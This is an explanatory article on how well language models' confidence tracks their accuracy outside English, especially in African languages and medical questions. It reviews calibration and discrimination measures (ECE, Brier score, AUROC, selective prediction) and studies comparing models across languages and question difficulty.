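# Can language models signal when they are outside their competence? Low-resource languages, dialects and unfamiliar disease settings

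## What does it mean for a model to signal the limits of its competence?

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it answers questions by producing one token at a time. It signals the limits of its competence when its reply, or information that software reads from its internal calculations, indicates that a particular answer is likely to be wrong. The signal may be a number, a phrase such as "I am not sure", or a decision not to answer. Such signals are most valuable where the model had little training text, as was the case for most of the world's languages. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 92% of the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was in English.

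Suppose a woman in Kenya, eight months pregnant, sends a message in Swahili to ask whether a bad headache and blurred vision are normal. Together they can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure, and she needs to see a clinician at once. A model that gives this advice in English may tell her in good Swahili to rest and drink more water. The wording gives no sign that this reply is wrong. Women in Kenya do send such questions to PROMPTS, a text-message service from Jacaranda Health. It runs on what AI4D's *Revolutionizing Maternal Healthcare with AI* describes as a Swahili-speaking language model, and it receives more than 15,000 maternal health questions a day, according to MIT Solve.

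How much less accurate a model's medical answers are in Swahili than in English depends heavily on the model. For *HealMed*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had medical experts check and correct translations of 1,000 medical questions, then ran 14 models on the multiple-choice and inference items. Mean accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The five proprietary models lost far less. Their accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu together was 1.9 to 5.5 points lower than in the six better-resourced languages. When ten of the models wrote free-text answers in Swahili, 39.6% of the answers had major fluency problems, which might put a reader on guard. Models rarely declined to answer. Of four proprietary models given 400 Swahili questions each, GPT-4o declined 1.5% and the other three declined none.

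In a smaller study, *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) looked directly for answers that were fluent but wrong. They wrote twelve clinical questions in English and matched them in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. In one, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop the six-month treatment. On a scale from 2 (correct) to −1 (actively harmful), five small models that can run on a local computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while one frontier model fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. With 128 responses, the study supports conclusions only about the pooled contrast, but that contrast is large. The researchers also proposed a Dangerous Confidence Rate, the share of responses that are at once unhedged, confident and clinically wrong. This measure is close to the concern here because it counts the errors a reader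 is liable to act on.

### Reliability, detection and disclosure

Signalling the limits of competence involves three separate steps, called here reliability, detection and disclosure. First, the model becomes less reliable on some kind of question. Second, some quantity inside the model, or in the pattern of its answers, changes along with that loss of reliability. Third, the reply or the software around it passes that change on to the user. A failure at one step is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model can answer medical questions in Swahili poorly while every measurable sign of doubt stays flat, or write a confident paragraph despite a clear internal sign of doubt.

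Psychologists similarly distinguish between how people monitor their own thinking and how they control what they do about it. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to language models, and treat the faithful communication of uncertainty separately from the accuracy of that uncertainty.

A transcript in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) illustrates what detection can look like. The model gpt-oss-20b received a physics question in Swahili about flashes of light on a screen. In its reasoning trace, the working text that some models produce before the answer, it struggled with the word *miale* (here, "flashes"), guessing first "force" and then "current". A reader of the trace would see the difficulty immediately, but the prompt asked for the final answer as an option letter, which could not express doubt.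 The researchers picked this single transcript to illustrate a failure of understanding, so it cannot show how regularly such remarks accompany wrong answers.

Disclosure is easier to observe from outside the model. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test of popular chatbots on 250 health questions in February 2025. The chatbots consistently answered with confidence and few caveats, and declined only twice. The test cannot show whether the models had no internal sign that half their answers were poor, or had one and did not disclose it. These problems need different remedies. Better instructions, or training that rewards frankness, might lead a model to disclose such a sign, but if there is none, they can do little except produce caveats at random. A standard line advising the reader to consult a doctor is similarly uninformative,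 because it appears under good and bad answers alike.

### The forms a signal can take

**Token probability** comes straight from the model's arithmetic. Before it writes a token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, researchers often keep only the scores z of the option letters:

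pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In a multiple-choice question, the model's answer is the option with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Beyond the Final Layer*. They chose multiple-choice questions partly because confidence is much harder to determine for free text, where the probability is split among many wordings of the same answer. People using a chat window can't see token probabilities, which are available only through the model's weights or an interface that returns them.

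**Self-consistency** requires only the ability to ask a model the same question repeatedly. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) drew ten one-letter answers from each model, with some randomness in the sampling, and measured confidence as the share that matched the most common answer. The method takes ten queries instead of one, and it misses consistent mistakes, since a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times scores a perfect 1.

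**Verbalised confidence** is the model's answer when asked how sure it is. An ordinary user can ask for it through any interface. But a stated "90%" is itself generated text and need not match the token probabilities. Grimbly collected verbalised confidence with a separate prompt, under which a model could choose a different answer from the one it gave before, so the stated confidence might not apply to the original answer.

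A **hedge** ("this is probably malaria") is verbalised confidence without a number. It is the form people see most often and the hardest to test, because someone must first decide what accuracy "probably" implies, and readers may interpret the word differently.

In **abstention**, a system acts on one of these signals by declining to answer when its confidence is below some level. If it also passes the question to a person, this is deferral. Abstention differs from refusal, in which a model declines because it judges a request harmful, but benchmarks do not always separate the two. *HealMed*, for example, counts every explicit non-answer as a declined question, whatever its cause. A system can also hand over questions for reasons other than doubt. MIT Solve describes PROMPTS as a service that answers common questions automatically and connects higher-risk ones to nurses. Under that description,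 the handover depends on danger to the patient, so a routine question that the model misread would not trigger it.

Engineers with access to a model's weights can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right.

### Low-resource languages and distribution shift

A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training, but there is no agreed cut-off. Yang and colleagues describe such languages as having scarce linguistic resources and limited technical support, and they classify Thai as high-resource. *HealMed* uses a six-level scale based on the amount of labelled data and digital text, and places Thai in its lower-resource group with Swahili and Zulu. Accuracy in Thai was 5.9 points below English, about the same as in Japanese and Chinese, so on this evidence the first classification fits Thai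 better. Neither scheme measures how much text in a language a given model was trained on, which developers seldom publish. The label is therefore a rough proxy for a model's exposure to a language, and it is even less reliable for dialects, because a widely written language can include regional varieties that few people write down.

Thin coverage is one case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Let x be a question and y its right answer. The data follow a joint distribution, which one can split in two ways:

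P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

In the first kind of shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes but the right answer to any given question does not. For example, the treatment for tuberculosis is the same when the question is asked in Swahili or in a dialect, but the model must work with words it has rarely seen.

In label shift, the frequencies of the right answers, P(y), change, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, a set of symptoms might appear in 60% of patients with malaria and in 20% of feverish patients without it. In a district where 40% of feverish patients have malaria, the probability that a patient with these symptoms has it is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or 67%. In a district where 2% do, a patient may describe the symptoms in identical words, but the probability is 0.012 /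 (0.012 + 0.196), or about 6%.

This difference matters for detection because changed inputs put unfamiliar words in the text, which a model may have trouble with, as gpt-oss-20b did, while changed frequencies may not show in the text at all. A model with no information about the place then has no sign that anything is different, however well it recognizes unfamiliar language. Actual deployments usually involve both changes. For example, a question in Hausa about fever is unusual in its wording and also comes from a region with its own pattern of disease.

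### Measuring whether confidence can be trusted

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, the answers it gives with confidence p are correct with probability p. Of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), the starting point for modern work on calibration in neural networks, compared a 110-layer image classifier with an older 5-layer one. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

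To put a number on the mismatch, one sorts the n answers into M bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each. With nₘ answers in bin m, the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is perfect. The value depends somewhat on the bins: Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, whereas Grimbly used 15 bins with equal numbers of answers. It also depends on whose questions are included. If a model reports 0.8 confidence on every answer, and is right on 90% of its English answers and 70% of an equal number of Swahili ones, the pooled ECE is zero, although the model is overconfident in Swahili and underconfident in English.

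The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence pᵢ in each answer and the outcome cᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

A lower score is better. The score depends on both calibration and how well the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so a bad score does not show which of the two is poor.

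Discrimination isolates the separating. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask how often the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie worth one half:

AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ · P(p_right = p_wrong)

A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not discriminate at all. In Grimbly's example, a model is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to believe.

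What a deployer usually wants is to use the better answers and set the rest aside. This is selective prediction, an idea several decades old that Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought to deep networks. They pair a classifier with a rule that outputs "don't know" whenever confidence falls below a threshold θ. Two quantities describe the result:

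coverage = (answers with confidence at or above θ) / (all questions)

selective error = (wrong answers at or above θ) / (all answers at or above θ)

Raising the threshold θ normally lowers both coverage and error. A deployer can set the highest tolerable error and maximise coverage, or set the coverage and minimise error. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats these as separate problems. The rule depends only on the order of the confidence values. Geifman and El-Yaniv make this point in defence of softmax outputs, which may be poor probability estimates but still rank answers well.

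They also showed how to choose θ so that the error rate stays under a user's target with high probability. Their procedure sorts a sample of questions with known answers by confidence, then searches for a threshold at which a statistical upper bound on the true error is below the target. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, it guaranteed an error of at most 2% with probability 99.9% while the network still answered almost 60% of cases. (An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses.) The guarantee assumes that the sample and the later questions come from the same distribution, so it doesn't apply when a threshold chosen on an English sample is used for Swahili.

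### One hundred questions

A small example shows how these measures behave together. A model answers 100 questions in English and gets 80 right.

Suppose first that the model reports a confidence of 0.8 for every answer. Its confidence equals its accuracy, so ECE is 0. Every right answer ties with every wrong one, so AUROC is 0.5. Abstention doesn't help, because a threshold of 0.8 or lower keeps all 100 answers, 20% of them wrong, and a higher threshold keeps none.

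Now suppose that the model reports 0.95 on 60 questions, of which 57 are right, and 0.575 on the other 40, of which 23 are right. Accuracy is still 80%, and ECE is still 0, because 57/60 is 0.95 and 23/40 is 0.575, but confidence now helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Pairing each of the 80 right answers with each of the 20 wrong ones gives 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 57 × 17 = 969 of them, and 57 × 3 + 23 × 17 = 562 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (969 + 281) / 1,600, or about 0.78. With a threshold of 0.9, the model answers 60 questions and gets 3 wrong, which is 60% coverage at 5% selective error.

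The model is then asked the same questions in a second language. It gives each question the same confidence value as before, but now only 48 of the 60 confident answers are right. Suppose that 23 of the other 40 answers are right, as before.

| Reported confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Coverage at threshold 0.9 | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 0.8 on all 100 | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0% | none answered |
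| English, 0.95 on 60 and 0.575 on 40 | 80% | 0 | 0.126 | 0.78 | 60% | 5% |
| Second language, same confidence values | 71% | 0.09 | 0.207 | 0.63 | 60% | 20% |

Coverage is unchanged, so an operator who tracks only how many questions the system answers sees nothing unusual. The error rate among answers that reach users has risen from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5. These numbers are invented, but *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) reports a real rise in errors. With a threshold set on English, the error rate among accepted answers in Tamil doubled from 5% to 10%, even though coverage fell to 80%.

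The standard repair for confidence that runs too high is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced as a one-parameter version of an older method called Platt scaling. It divides every logit by a positive constant T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. With four options and logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the top option has a probability of 0.81 at T = 1 and 0.55 at T = 2. The top option doesn't change, so neither does accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also notes. One chooses T by fitting the model's probabilities to a held-out set of questions with known answers. Because the same T applies to every question, the method suits a model that is similarly overconfident on all questions. It works less well for a model that is calibrated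 in English and overconfident in Swahili, unless each language has its own T and its own labelled questions. Guo and colleagues, like Geifman and El-Yaniv, assume that the fitting data and the later data come from the same distribution.

Recalibration has limits even with labelled questions in the second language. Histogram binning, another method that Guo and colleagues tested, replaces the confidence in each bin with the accuracy measured there. In the example, it would change 0.95 to 0.80 and leave 0.575 alone. ECE would return to 0, and users would see accurate confidence figures. But the order of the answers would not change, so AUROC would stay at 0.63, and at a threshold of 0.9 the system would answer nothing. Lowering the threshold would not restore the 5% error rate of the English service, because the 60 answers with the highest confidence are still wrong 20% of the time. To get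 back to 5% errors, the model would need either better answers in that language or a confidence signal that can identify the 12 wrong answers among those 60.

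## How well does confidence match accuracy outside English?

The model in the invented example above kept the same confidence in its second language while its accuracy fell. Most real models that researchers have tested are worse calibrated outside English, but some are too confident there and others are not confident enough. The size of the calibration gap between English and other languages also depends on how researchers measure confidence.

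### The first studies

Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, tested mBERT and XLM-R, two multilingual models older than today's chatbots. They fine-tuned each model on a task in English, then gave it the same task in other languages. When XLM-R judged whether one sentence follows from another, its ECE was 7.3% in English and an average of 13.3% in the other languages, reaching 19.1% in Swahili. ECE tended to be higher in languages with less training text. The correlation between ECE and the amount of training text was −0.80 on this task and −0.85 on a test of cause and effect. It was only about half as strong on two tasks that covered mostly well-resourced languages.

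Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, found a similar gap when models answered questions by finding the answer in a passage. They fine-tuned five models of up to 7 billion parameters on English questions and tested them on 1,190 questions in 12 languages. ECE averaged 7.3% in English and 18% in the other languages. They emphasise that ECE rose by 145% while the rate of wrong answers rose by only 70%, but the relative rise in ECE is large mainly because ECE in English was so low. In percentage points, ECE rose by 11 and the rate of wrong answers by 23.

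In both studies the models had learned the task only in English, so the unfamiliar language was only part of the difficulty. Most later studies prompt general-purpose models directly, which is closer to how people use them.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023) put 1,000 trivia questions to GPT-3.5 in six languages to study how confidently it worded its answers. One native speaker per language judged the replies. In English, 83% of the answers were right and 99% sounded confident. In Hindi, about one in eight was right and all of them sounded confident. Most of the Amharic replies were unintelligible, so readers could at least tell that something was wrong. Token probabilities correlated weakly to moderately with correctness in every language except Hindi, so in most languages they gave some sign of error that the wording did not. In Hindi, neither gave a usable warning.

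Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, compared three measures of a model's confidence in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai: token probability, a number the model stated, and P(True), the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Averaged over the three measures and four sets of general questions, GPT-3.5's ECE was 23% in English, about 30% in Chinese, Japanese and French, and 41% in Thai. Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta, did as well in French as in English. On questions about a particular country's culture, history or geography, models generally did best in that country's own language.

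### Eight models on the same questions

The broadest comparison is a University of Cambridge study by Zhou and colleagues, first posted in October 2025 and since revised. They tested eight open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of four-option questions translated by humans. From MMMLU, which has exam-style questions, they used 1,000 questions in each of 15 languages. From Belebele, which tests reading comprehension, they used 400 in each of 122 language variants. Every prompt included eight solved examples in the same language as the question. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the option letter it chose.

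The table shows the MMMLU results, with ECE in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | Gap | Gap without below-chance languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 18.5 | 17.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 17.1 | 10.2 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 10.3 | 1.8 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
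| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 1.6 | – | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | −1.4 | – | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The fifth column is a recalculation from the study's per-language results, which cover six of the models. Some of the study's averages include languages in which a model scored far below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Mistral, for example, got 4.5% of the Arabic questions right and 0.1% of the Bengali ones. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain such low scores. More likely, the model's output often didn't fit the expected answer format. Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration at or below chance, but their averages include these languages. Excluding them hardly changes LLaMA3's gap but nearly eliminates Mistral's.

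Olmo3 is the one exception to the pattern in ECE. Its calibration is slightly worse in English than in the other languages, but poor in all of them. The smaller gaps are also uncertain. When the researchers resampled the questions, the 95% intervals for English and the other languages overlapped for Phi, Qwen3 and Olmo3.

Comparing Alibaba's two Qwen models is a rough test of whether training on more languages helps. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens in 29 languages, and Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 119. The gap in ECE between English and other languages fell from 5.5 points to 1.6. Zhou and colleagues credit the wider language coverage, and using two models from one developer removes some other differences. But Qwen3 also had twice as much training text, and about 2 points of Qwen2.5's gap come from Yoruba alone, where it got 2% of the questions right. The gap in discrimination did not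 shrink, with AUROC 0.08 lower outside English for Qwen2.5 and 0.09 lower for Qwen3. So Qwen3's confidence is closer to its accuracy on average, but it still separates its right answers from its wrong ones less well outside English.

Discrimination was lower outside English in all eight models, and the intervals overlapped only for Olmo3. This contradicts Xue and colleagues, who found that AUROC varied little between languages. The choice of languages or models can't explain the disagreement, because both studies tested the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 (the "LLaMA3" of the table) in Japanese. Using token probability, Xue and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.77 in Japanese and 0.75 in English, while Zhou and colleagues measured 0.62 and 0.80. The tasks differed, since most questions in *MLINGCONF* required a written answer instead of an option letter, but it is unknown whether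 that explains the whole difference.

### Too little confidence, or too much

ECE counts both underconfidence and overconfidence, but they have different consequences. Underconfidence leads a system to withhold good answers or pass them to a person unnecessarily, while overconfidence lets wrong answers through.

LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English. Its accuracy there averaged 41% and its confidence 35%, compared with 61% and 59% in English. In the other languages, 79% of its correct answers had confidence below 0.5, so a system that accepted only answers above that level would discard most of the correct ones. Aya, which Cohere built for multilingual use, was overconfident in every language, including English. Its confidence averaged 77% over the 15 languages, and its accuracy averaged 49%.

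Zhou and colleagues attribute these patterns to training. Meta concentrated on English in the final stages of training LLaMA3, while Aya's developers aimed for broad language coverage and paid less attention to calibration. The explanation fits both models, and the researchers also report that confidence taken from layers shortly before LLaMA3's last one was better calibrated in most languages other than English. But they did not vary either model's training, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Other work suggests that models are overconfident outside English. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, found that training models to follow instructions raised their confidence in low-resource languages with little or no gain in accuracy. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* reports that confidence fell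 outside English, but only about half as much as accuracy.

"Underconfident" also only partly describes LLaMA3. Its confidence was on average about 7 points below its accuracy, which accounts for less than a third of its 23% ECE. In Swahili, its average confidence (31.5%) nearly matched its accuracy (32.2%), yet its ECE was 23.8%. The model must have been underconfident at some confidence levels and overconfident at others, so that the errors cancelled in the average. Raising or lowering all its confidence scores by the same amount would not fix this.

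Part of the shortfall may come from the answer format. If the probabilities of four options add up to 100%, the largest is at least 25%. LLaMA3's average confidence was 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese, so some probability must have gone to tokens other than the four letters. A low value could therefore reflect the chance that the model would write something other than a letter, rather than uncertainty about the answer.

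The ECE gap between English and the other languages was 5 to 7 points instead of 18 when Zhou and colleagues measured LLaMA3's confidence in two other ways, on a sample of 200 questions per language. When they scored the full text of each option instead of its letter, ECE was 20.1% in English and 27.0% in the other languages. When they let the model write its answer and took the probability of the letter it wrote, the figures were 6.7% and 12.2%.

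With free-text answers, models could instead be overconfident. LLaMA3 solved 14% of a set of mathematics problems in Bengali, and its ECE, measured from the average probability of the tokens it wrote, was 73%. Underconfidence can't produce a gap that large at 14% accuracy, so the model must have been extremely overconfident. Token probabilities in a long answer partly reflect how predictable the wording is, and a wrong solution can have very predictable wording. Across four ways of measuring confidence, ECE averaged 15% in English and 30% in the other languages on these problems, and 18% and 35% on open trivia questions. P(True) was an exception on the mathematics problems, with similar values in every language, perhaps because the researchers asked the follow-up question in English.

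The same model can therefore be underconfident when choosing an option letter and far too confident when writing out an answer. People mostly ask chatbots for written answers, so multiple-choice tests may suggest a model is underconfident when it is overconfident in ordinary use.

### Good calibration on guesses

Outside English, LLaMA3 was best calibrated in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and Benin, with an ECE of 8.2%. Its average confidence of 29.4% was close to its accuracy of 27.4%, which is barely better than guessing on four-option questions. Its AUROC was 0.58, so its confidence was little help in picking out the correct answers.

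A good Brier score doesn't imply high accuracy either. LLaMA3 scored 0.194 in Yoruba, its best result in any language except English, but only 27.4% of its answers were correct. A model with the same accuracy that reported 27.4% confidence on every question would score 0.199. Aya's accuracy in Yoruba was similar, at 26.4%, but its ECE was 30%. LLaMA3's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than Aya's did, but both models got most questions wrong.

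On Belebele, expected calibration error (ECE) is often misleading when considered without accuracy. LLaMA3 had an accuracy of 32.5% and an ECE of 2.1% in Lao, compared with 86.8% and 13.4% in German. Ranking languages by ECE alone would make the model seem safer to use in Lao.

Meta hasn't published LLaMA3's training data, so Zhou and colleagues used each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to estimate how much text the model had seen in that language. Across the Belebele languages, a larger share went with a better Brier score (a rank correlation of −0.59, since lower scores are better) and a higher AUROC (0.66). The Brier score also improves when a model knows more, so the first correlation is weak evidence about calibration in particular. The AUROC correlation is more informative, because it shows that LLaMA3 tended to be worse at telling its right answers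 from its wrong ones in languages with less web text.

### Which models the evidence covers

Nearly all of these results come from small and medium-sized open models. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, extended the range to 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They tested English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, none of which they classify as low-resource. Expected calibration error was significantly lower in English than in every other language except French. On multiple-choice questions, token probability was the best-calibrated measure of confidence and stated percentages were the worst. Language still predicted calibration after they adjusted for accuracy. Grimbly takes this comparison further by matching languages on difficulty.

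Larger models had lower ECE in that study, but size hasn't always helped. Zhou and colleagues measured an ECE of 23.5% over the 15 MMMLU languages for a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, against 22.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. They stored the larger model's weights at reduced precision to save memory. In Yang and colleagues' results, the ECE of XLM-R rose from 12.4% for the smaller version to 21.6% for the larger, although they concluded that calibration improves with size.

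None of these studies includes the strongest commercial models of 2026, and there appear to be no published results on those models' confidence by language. One obstacle is that companies often don't release the models' token probabilities, as Terranova and colleagues note, but verbalised confidence and self-consistency can be tested without them. The proprietary models in *HealMed* lost much less accuracy outside English than the open ones, so their calibration may also worsen less. But a model that makes fewer errors doesn't necessarily flag the ones that remain, and GPT-3.5, the only commercial model in the studies above, sounded confident in all of its Hindi answers.

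## Is the confidence signal weaker, or are the questions harder?

A model's confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones less well in Swahili than in English for two reasons. The confidence signal may be weaker in Swahili, even on questions that are equally hard for the model in both languages. Or the signal may work the same way in both languages but do poorly on hard questions, and many more questions are hard for the model in Swahili. The comparisons in the previous section do not isolate either cause, because the models usually got fewer answers right outside English.

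The remedy depends on the cause. A better way of measuring confidence might recover information the model already has if the signal is weaker, but if the questions are harder, the model probably has to learn the language better first.

An AUROC depends heavily on the mix of questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) illustrates this with two questions, each answered ten times. The model gets the easy question right nine times and the hard one right once, and its confidence is 1 for every answer to the easy question and 0 for every answer to the hard one. The AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.9, but within either question it is 0.5, no better than chance. The higher overall figure comes entirely from the model's higher confidence on the easier question. If nearly every Swahili question is hard for a model, differences in difficulty can raise its AUROC less.

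Accuracy also affects ECE directly. If a model reports 80% confidence on every answer, its ECE is 0 when 80% of the answers are right and 0.2 when 60% are. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, compared models using three ways of controlling for accuracy. At least one of the three reversed the ECE ranking in 72% of 120 comparisons. The study compared models, but accuracy affects ECE in the same way when comparing languages.

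### Hard questions in English

Overconfidence grows with difficulty even when every question is in English. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to state their confidence on six sets of questions. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. To vary the difficulty without changing the type of question, they asked each model to guess the age at death of an American of a given sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They used US life tables to find the true probability. For a margin of one year, the stated probability averaged 34.2%, and the true figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, the stated probability averaged 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%.

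Michael and colleagues attribute this to a noisy signal. Confidence only partly follows accuracy, so when accuracy falls, confidence falls by less. Confidence followed the true probability more closely in reasoning models (a correlation of 0.94) than in the others (0.48). Several reasoning models had probably memorised the life tables, but overconfidence still grew with difficulty among answers that showed no sign of memorisation. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in twelve models, whose stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points on standard tasks and 42 on hard ones.

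Discrimination can also fall to near chance on hard questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether low confidence could be used to decide when a model should consult medical documents. Qwen2.5-32B got 72% of questions from the US medical licensing exam right, with an AUROC of 0.78. On specialist questions with ten options, it got 15% right, with an AUROC of 0.51. Documents helped most on the specialist questions, raising accuracy to 26%, but confidence gave almost no indication of when to consult them.

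A model can therefore be overconfident and rank its answers poorly even when the language stays the same. To find out whether African languages add a separate problem, researchers have to compare questions in those languages with English questions of similar difficulty.

### The same questions in 17 languages

Grimbly made this comparison for English and 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Ewe and Luganda. The two main tests come from *IrokoBench* (2024), for which Adelani, Ojo and colleagues recruited professional translators. AfriMMLU has 500 four-option questions per language on elementary mathematics, geography, microeconomics, international law and global facts. AfriXNLI has 600 sentence pairs per language, and the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

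These items are parallel, so the subject matter is the same in every language. But Adelani and colleagues chose the AfriMMLU subjects partly because they considered them culturally unbiased, and none is medical. The results therefore give little evidence about questions that depend on local knowledge. Faulty translations could also lower accuracy, whatever the model's ability. For example, every system tested scored at chance on the Lingala version of AfriXNLI, which suggests that some items are faulty. However, leaving Lingala out barely changes the results.

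Most of the analyses use seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Grimbly asked each question several times with the options in different positions, because models can favour a particular position. On AfriMMLU, the models answered 69% of the questions correctly in English and 35% in the African languages. The AUROC of token probability was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages on AfriMMLU, and 0.78 and 0.58 on AfriXNLI.

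Having fewer right answers doesn't produce the gap by itself. When Grimbly discarded right English answers at random until accuracy matched the African-language level, the gap stayed the same. This is because AUROC doesn't depend on how many answers are right, and random removal doesn't change the typical confidence of the right answers that remain. Any explanation based on difficulty must therefore depend on which questions the model gets right.

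Grimbly measured each question's difficulty by how many of 5,226 other models got the English version wrong on a public leaderboard. A second difficulty score used the errors of the other models in the study. The table shows the AUROC in the African languages minus the AUROC in English on AfriMMLU. A negative number means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in the African languages.

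| Comparison | Difficulty from leaderboard models | Difficulty from other models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 | −0.216 |
| All African questions against the hardest English ones, with accuracy matched | +0.015 | +0.024 |
| The same hard questions in both languages | −0.046 | −0.062 |
| All English questions, with more weight on hard ones until accuracy matches | −0.001 | −0.048 |
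| Equal English difficulty | −0.191 | −0.157 |

For the second row, Grimbly added English questions, starting with the hardest, until English accuracy reached the African level. The gap nearly disappears because confidence in English also predicts correctness poorly on those questions, with an AUROC of only 0.54 on the hardest tenth. The models answer many of the hardest English questions wrongly with high confidence, so the calibration comparison also reverses. ECE is 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English across all questions, but 0.09 lower when the English set contains only these hard questions.

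This comparison gives the African languages an advantage because their questions still range from easy to hard, while the English set has only hard questions left. AUROC can be higher on a mixed set because confidence can separate the easy questions from the hard ones. When both sets are restricted to the same hard questions, a small gap in favour of English returns, so difficulty does not seem to explain everything.

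To compare the two languages at equal English difficulty, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten groups by that difficulty, calculated AUROC within each group for both languages, and averaged the results. Separating easy questions from hard ones then adds little to AUROC in either language. Between 54% and 91% of the gap between the languages remains, depending on the difficulty score and how the groups are weighted, and the remaining gap appears in all seven models.

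### Why the two causes remain mixed

Matching questions by their difficulty in English doesn't make them equally difficult in Yoruba. In the four easiest groups, accuracy was 46 to 56 percentage points lower in the African languages than in English, while in the hardest group it was 1 point lower. The gap in AUROC closely followed the gap in accuracy (a correlation of 0.86), and was near zero where accuracy was equal. This doesn't establish that difficulty explains the AUROC gap, because where accuracy was close it was also near chance in both languages, and confidence can then do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Grimbly therefore concludes that either a weaker confidence signal or harder questions could account for the remaining gap.

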